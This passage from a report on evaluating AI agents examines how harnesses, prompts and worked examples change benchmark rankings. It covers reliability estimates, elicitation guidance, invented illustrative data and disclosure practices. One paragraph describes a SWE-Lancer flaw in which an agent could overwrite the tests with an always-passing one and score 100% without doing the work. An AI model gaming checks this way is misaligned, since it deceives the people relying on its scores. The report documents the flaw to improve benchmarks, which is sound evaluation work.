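Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated the parts of the score statistically, mainly from nearly 30,000 runs on the nine benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues had tested. They asked how reliably each benchmark ranks models if the ranking is supposed to hold in other harnesses too. For *n*ₜ tasks and *n*ₕ harnesses, the reliability is

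*V*(model) / [ *V*(model) + *V*(model × task)/*n*ₜ + *V*(model × harness)/*n*ₕ + *V*(rest)/(*n*ₜ*n*ₕ) ],

where each *V* is a variance. A value of 1 means that the measured order is free of error. The harness effect itself is absent because it moves every model equally. Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms in the denominator but leaves the interaction between model and harness untouched, so with one or two harnesses the reliability has a ceiling below 1.

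Estimated reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by less than 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

These estimates are rough, since each benchmark had only two or three harnesses. For example, Hardy and colleagues estimate the agreement between two harnesses' rankings on Online-Mind2Web at 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The data also contain few repeated runs, so the analysis cannot separate noise from the possibility that a model does well on a particular task only in a particular harness. The argument about the ceiling does not depend on the exact numbers, and it also applies to prompts. Running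 5,000 tasks with one prompt would give a very precise score for each model with that prompt, but would not show how the models' ranking would change with another.

### How much of a harness effect is the prompt?

None of these comparisons changed the prompt alone.

| Comparison | What changed besides the prompt | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | Whether the agent could stop early | From −4.9 to +11.2 points |
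| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Tools, control loop, handling of files and images | Up to 44 points for GPT-5.4 with the same reasoning setting |
| GAIA | Control loop, and for ReAct also the tools | Up to 28 points |
| Controlled SWE-bench grid | Context compression, tool definitions, retries, checks, rollback | 8.5 to 13.0 points |
| SWE-bench leaderboard | Potentially everything, including the team and the date | Median range of 15.6 points |

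On GAIA, ReAct had a web browser, while the two planning harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. Opus 4.7 did about equally well in the two planning harnesses, so nearly all of its 28-point gap is between harnesses with different tools. Comparing the two planning harnesses is cleaner because they had identical tools, although their control loops differed as well as their prompts. This comparison shows a clear difference for Haiku 4.5, which did much worse on the easier questions when it had to write a full plan first.

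Starace and colleagues describe the PaperBench result as a sign of models' sensitivity to prompting, but removing the option to stop early plausibly caused much of it, because the models that gained had tended to stop too soon. Claude's loss is harder to explain that way, and Starace and colleagues suspect that the new prompt suited OpenAI's models better. They expected that Claude might beat o1's 24.4% if BasicAgent lost only the option to stop. Testing four versions of the harness, with the old and new prompts each run with and without that option, would separate the two effects. Comparing the prompts within each setting would show the prompt's own effect and whether the new prompt helps only an agent that has to keep working.

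Chen and colleagues came closer to changing the prompt alone. Their standard harness gives the agent only its last result and its own notes at each step. One variant put the full history of the run into the prompt and left the simulator, the grader and the remaining text unchanged. This adds information, so it is more than a change of wording. The share of systems that GPT-6 Astra both fixed and explained rose from 41% to 56% (p = 0.021). This 15-point rise is smaller than the 20-point drop for GPT-6.1 Sol in an unchanged rerun, although Astra's own reruns varied less, at 48% and 39%.

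GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43% with the full history, 11 points above its 32% average across three standard runs. The first of those runs was the best and also scored 43%, so comparing against it alone would have shown no difference.

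## Does leaving out worked examples make a comparison fairer?

An evaluator can use more tasks and repeated runs to show that a prompt helps one model more than another, but not to decide which prompt to use. Leaving out worked examples gives every model only the instructions, the tools and the task, which seems neutral, but whether it makes a comparison fairer depends on what the comparison is for.

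### Three meanings of fair

Suppose an airline is choosing between two models for its customer service. An evaluator could give both models the same prompt, spend a week on each model looking for the prompt that gives it the highest score, or test both with the prompt that the airline's engineers plan to deploy. All three tests are fair in some sense, but they compare different scores.

| Meaning of fair | Score to compare for each model *m* |
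|---|---|
| Every model gets the same prompt | *S*(*m*, *c*₀, *j*₀) |
| Every model gets equal effort | *S*(*m*, *ĉ*(*m*), *j*₀) |
| The test matches real use | Σ *w*(*c*) · *S*(*m*, *c*, *j*₀), summed over prompts *c* |

Here *ĉ*(*m*) is the harness with the best prompt that the evaluator found for model *m* within a fixed budget, and *w*(*c*) is the share of real use that involves prompt *c*. The scorer *j*₀ is the same in every row. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators always to score outputs in the same way, but its advice on prompts depends on the goal. To find out what a model is capable of, the evaluator may have to adapt the prompt to the model, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. The document does not formally cover agent tests, but the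 Network considers many of its practices applicable to them.

The three meanings can produce different rankings only when model and prompt interact. Without an interaction, the gap between two models would be the same with any prompt, and the best prompt for one would also be the best for the other. On ALFWorld, Claude Opus was 30 points ahead of GPT-4-0613 with the original examples. If each model uses whichever of two prompts gives it the higher score, one with thoughts in the examples and one without, GPT-4-0613 leads by 13 points. With about 60 games per model, that lead could be chance, but GPT-4-0613 is no longer 30 points behind.

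A test may also have to reflect more than one kind of use. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must match their efforts to bring out a model's abilities both to what potential misusers could do and to how the company expects people to use the model. A determined attacker might try hundreds of prompts, while an ordinary user types one sentence, so a single prompt is unlikely to represent both.

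### Leaks, copying and unknown commands

The argument for leaving out worked examples is that they can leak test tasks, give the agent a solution to copy, or happen to suit one model, and that they increase the cost of tokens.

Worked examples can leak test material, as τ-bench's example file shows. But an evaluator can prevent this by checking the examples against the test tasks, and leaving examples out doesn't stop agents from getting undeserved scores in other ways. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, stored its tests in an archive that the agent could modify. An agent could replace them with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports this flaw and presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build or use such benchmarks.

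The checklist has no item on worked examples, but its definition of a valid task helps assess them. A task is valid if an agent can solve it *if and only if* the agent has the ability the test is meant to measure. If the prompt contains a solution to copy, an agent without the ability can pass, which violates the "only if". Deleting the examples from ALFWorld's original prompt would fix this, but it would also leave the prompt without the commands. An agent with the ability could then fail, which violates the "if".

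An evaluator can avoid both problems by replacing the examples with a list of commands, which fits the checklist's advice to state tool versions and answer formats explicitly. The evaluator can also use examples from unrelated tasks. The prompt of smolagents, the general agent library described earlier, has four worked examples about documents, arithmetic and web search. They show the model how to call a tool, read the result and submit an answer, but not how to change a flight or repair a Python project.

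METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, draws a similar line in its guidelines for eliciting a model's abilities. It distinguishes three kinds of failure:

- *Spurious* failures have a simple fix that works across nearly all tasks. They include formatting errors and not knowing how the tools work.
- *Real* failures have no obvious fix. They include lacking a fact or hint that matters only for a particular task.
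- *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix for some tasks, but the same fix may cause problems on others.

Evaluators should correct every spurious failure, even one that first appears during the final test. They can fix the cause and rerun the task, continue the run from the point of failure, or count the task as a success. They should try to reduce real failures using a separate set of development tasks, but should not correct any that still occur in the final test.

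By this standard, the cleaning command in the lettuce example is legitimate help because it applies to every object the agent might have to clean, but the location of a particular knife is not. The sequence "find, take, clean, put down" is harder to classify, since it solves one of the six types of chore but would mislead an agent on some of the others.

Bhambri and colleagues kept the parser under which GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld because they wanted to give every model the same conditions. Under METR's guidelines, an evaluator would correct the parser or the instruction before drawing any conclusion about what GPT-4o can do. This can conflict with keeping conditions the same for every model.

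METR describes its guidelines as reasoned guesses. When it published them, it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or tested whether the three kinds of failure are distinct in practice. METR also warns in its *autonomy evals guide* that evaluators will overestimate a model if they wrongly treat some of its failures as spurious. Worked examples carry this risk because evaluators can easily describe a helpful procedure as mere information about the interface.

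### A prompt without examples can favour a model too

The developers of BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, chose a bare prompt so that the scores would reflect the models and not extra optimisation. Pengyu Zhu and colleagues quote them as saying that they "deliberately avoid using techniques like prompt engineering and ReAct". Leaving out worked examples removes one source of bias, since an example may suit one model better than another, but the remaining instructions can also suit one model better.

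Leaving worked examples out of an instruction developed on one model does not make it neutral. The extra instruction that the Claude models needed on ALFWorld, for example, made GPT-3.5-Turbo fail almost every game. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, notes in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* that current elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

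Even a prompt without worked examples may not reach every model in the same form. BFCL passes tool calls and their results through a function-calling interface when a model supports one, and as plain text when it doesn't. Companies' interfaces also differ in the tool definitions they accept. For example, Google's software for Gemini allows a general dictionary as a parameter type, but OpenAI's interface rejects it, so evaluators have to rewrite the definition for one of them or restrict it for both.

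A model trained on many thousands of runs with a particular tool format has already seen the equivalent of worked examples in that format. A zero-shot test that uses the format can therefore give it an advantage over a model that has to work out the interface during the test. Putting an example in the prompt could narrow that gap.

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point to this possibility when they discuss public results from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 79.8% in the nine harnesses they list, but its lowest score came in Claude Code, the harness made by the model's developer, Anthropic. If familiarity with a harness were the main influence, we would expect Claude Code to be near the top. GPT-5.4's results on CORE-Bench fit that expectation better, since it scored highest in OpenAI's own harness.

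These comparisons can't isolate the effect of familiarity, because the harnesses differ in many other ways. A direct test would give a model the same tools in two formats, one common in its training and one new, and run each with and without a worked example. If the example helped mainly with the new format, the zero-shot score would partly reflect which formats the developer had trained the model on.

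### Cost and the risk of underestimating a model

Leaving out worked examples usually saves money, though less when an example helps the agent finish in fewer steps, as it did on AppWorld. Cost affects fairness only indirectly, for instance if a limit on total tokens leaves an agent with a long example fewer tokens for the task.

A more serious objection to leaving out worked examples is that it may hide what a model can do. On AppWorld, one similar example nearly doubled GPT-4o's success rate. Such an underestimate could lead a customer to buy the wrong product, or a government testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack to permit the release of a dangerous model. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. That figure covers tools and agent harnesses as well as prompts, so it isn't an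 estimate of the effect of worked examples.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their safety tests, including the assumption that they elicited the model's abilities adequately. They add that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions well. A zero-shot score needs such a defence as much as any other score. If a developer tested several kinds of example and none of them helped, that would be good evidence of adequate elicitation, but a rule against examples would not be evidence of it.

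Capability tests need not always include examples. DeepSeek-R1 did worse with them, and the labelled examples in TraceBench may have done slight harm. For some models, a thorough search for the best prompt will end with a zero-shot prompt. The evaluator should then report the search, since the examples were left out as a result of it and not on a principle chosen in advance.

### A ranking that reverses

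The following numbers are invented. Two models, A and B, attempt the same tasks with four prompts. We assume there are enough tasks and repeated runs to make chance unimportant.

| Prompt (invented data) | Model A (%) | Model B (%) | A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60 | 48 | +12 |
| Zero-shot with a full list of commands | 61 | 57 | +4 |
| Few-shot, example set 1 | 58 | 66 | −8 |
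| Few-shot, example set 2 | 62 | 63 | −1 |

Model A scores 12 points higher than Model B zero-shot but 8 points lower with the first set of examples. Adding the examples lowers A's score by 2 points and raises B's by 18, so the interaction is 20 points.

The zero-shot ranking correctly shows which model does better when given only the tools and the task. It doesn't show that A is better at planning or solving problems. Adding a list of commands reduced A's lead from 12 points to 4, so most of the lead came from A's ability to work without that information. A may have seen similar commands in training, or it may have been better at recovering from rejected ones. Reading the runs would help distinguish these explanations.

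The few-shot ranking shows which model does better after seeing these particular solved tasks. B gains 9 points more from the first set of examples than from the list of commands, so the examples probably supply something besides syntax. B may have learned a useful way of working, or it may have copied a procedure that happens to fit this benchmark. If B still scored 66% with examples from unrelated tasks, copying a task-specific procedure could not explain the extra gain.

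A company should prefer A if its customers will type short requests into a bare agent, and B if it can maintain a good set of examples and its tasks resemble those in the benchmark. A safety evaluator can judge each model separately against a threshold for concern. If that threshold were 55%, an evaluator who ran only the zero-shot test would have cleared B, even though B exceeds the threshold with each of the other three prompts.

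### Four ways to run the comparison

Each protocol would summarise the invented results differently.

| Protocol | Result in the invented example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot for all | A leads by 12 | Favours models that already know the interface |
| One shared set of examples for all | B leads by 8 or by 1 | Depends on which examples the evaluator picks |
| Best prompt for each model, at equal budget | B leads by 4 (66 to 62) | Equal effort is hard to define, and selection inflates scores |
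| Every model with every prompt | A leads by 1.75 on average, with a lead between −8 and +12 | Costs several times as much, and the average depends on the mix of prompts |

Running every model zero-shot is the easiest protocol to reproduce. Adding a full description of the interface removes some of its bias with little downside. A single shared example can help models that don't know the interface, but the choice of example is arbitrary, and that choice mattered a lot on DETOUR.

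Choosing the best-scoring prompt for each model can inflate the model's score. Suppose an evaluator tries several equally good prompts, and each measured score has an independent error of 2 points. The best of four will look about 2 points better than it is, and the best of twelve about 3 points better. A model tested with more prompts therefore has an advantage even if none of the prompts helped. To prevent this, the International Network tells evaluators to develop prompts on different tasks from the ones they report. As a starting point, it suggests using 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, then 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test.

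Those proportions are hard to apply to agent benchmarks, which are often small. A 200-task benchmark would have only 40 to 60 tasks for the final test, far too few for a single run to detect a 5-point improvement reliably. The Network says its percentages are rules of thumb and that the absolute number of tuning tasks usually matters more. If a benchmark has separate training tasks, as AppWorld does, evaluators can tune prompts on those and keep the whole test set for the comparison.

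Evaluators who put equal effort into prompts for each model must also decide how to measure that effort. The same number of prompts may take more work for one model than for another, and a model's own developer may achieve more in an hour than someone new to it. Evaluators could instead have a program generate and test the same number of prompts for each model. This would be easier to check, although the program might write better prompts for some models than for others. Another check, from METR's guidelines, is to have a second team try to improve the result substantially. If that team succeeds easily with one model, the first team probably didn't put enough effort into that model.

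### Standardise the harness or disclose it?

In February 2026, Pengyu Zhu and colleagues proposed a shared harness for comparing models. Benchmarks would keep their own tasks and tools, while the harness would supply the same prompt structure, memory and parsing to every model. Each release would have a version number, and researchers would compare scores only within the same version. This follows the practice in computer hardware, where testers compare graphics processors on the same platform.

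Standardising the harness doesn't determine whether to include worked examples. The proposal suggests smolagents, which has four, as the reference harness, but BFCL's bare prompt would meet the demand for identical conditions equally well.

The paper also compares a standard test to a wind tunnel, where engineers fix the air density, temperature and speed so that only the shape of the wing varies. The comparison is helpful, but one wing may perform better at low speed and another at high speed, so engineers have to test at several speeds to learn which is better overall. Similarly, one agent may perform better with examples in the prompt and another without them, so finding the better agent overall can require testing both ways.

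The paper also compares controlled tests to a written exam. It accepts that they are less realistic than actual use, but argues that a candidate who fails the exam is unlikely to succeed in practice. GPT-5.4 is a counterexample, because it failed almost half of CORE-Bench's tasks in CORE-Agent but very few in Codex CLI. Anyone who relied on the CORE-Agent result would have badly underestimated how well the model performs in a real product.

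Zhang, Xu and colleagues took a different position in May 2026. They accept a fixed harness as one valid method, but point out that the resulting ranking holds only for that harness. As an alternative, they propose testing a grid of at least two models and two harnesses, with the same tasks, scoring and stopping rules throughout. For worked examples, this would mean running two models, each with and without the examples. This takes about twice as many runs as testing both models with one prompt, but it can reveal a reversal like the one in the invented data.

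They recommend reporting how often the ranking of two models reverses, together with a measure of the interaction called partial eta squared:

*η*ₚ² = *SS*(interaction) / [*SS*(interaction) + *SS*(error)]

*SS* is a sum of squared deviations, which measures how much variation a source accounts for. Partial eta squared is close to 1 when the interaction is large compared with the unexplained variation, but it doesn't show whether the ranking changes. A 20-point interaction leaves a model with a 40-point lead in front, while a 2-point interaction can reverse a 1-point lead. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise reporting both figures, and note that partial eta squared tends to be too high in small grids.

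They mainly demand that anyone who reports a score also disclose the harness in a structured "Harness Card". They acknowledge that disclosure may not stop someone from choosing a harness because it favours a particular model. A reader who sees one fully documented prompt still can't tell whether the evaluator tried ten others first. Preregistration would help, because the evaluator would write down the planned prompts and analyses before testing the models. The International Network regards this as best practice.

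### What a report should state

The outline of the Harness Card covers tools, context, retries and permissions, among other things, but doesn't list worked examples separately. A report that would let readers judge their effect should include the following:

- *The purpose of the comparison.* The report should state whether the evaluator wanted to compare models under the same prompt, find the best each could do, or predict performance in a particular product.
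- *The complete prompt.* This includes the full text of any worked examples, the tool descriptions, and the form in which each model received them. A template with a gap where the example belongs is not enough.
- *The origin of the examples.* Readers need to know who or what wrote them, how the evaluator chose them, and how the evaluator checked them against the test tasks.
- *The search for a prompt.* The report should give the number of prompts tried for each model, the tasks used to try them, and the results of the prompts that the evaluator discarded.
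- *The rules for the agent.* In advice on preventing cheating, the US standards agency NIST suggests stating clear rules in the task prompt and agreeing on what agents may use. Whether an agent may search the web, for example, should not depend on how a model interprets silence.
- *Failures caused by the interface.* Rejected commands and unreadable replies should have their own count, so that readers can see how much of a low score comes from them.
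- *Results for each prompt and task.* An average over prompts should come with the individual scores, the number of runs and an estimate of the uncertainty.

Gorinova and colleagues would also require the exact versions of the model, harness, environment and dataset, plus at least one test that changes something other than the model. The obvious test is to remove the worked examples if the benchmark has them, putting any information about the interface in the instructions, or to add an example from outside the test set if the benchmark is zero-shot. An evaluator who runs this test on only one model will learn how much the examples matter for that model, but not whether the ranking of models depends on them.

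For tests of dangerous abilities, METR asks evaluators to read every final test run that fell short of the best possible score and explain why it did. It also asks them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. An evaluator who has tried only a zero-shot prompt would find it hard to declare this honestly.
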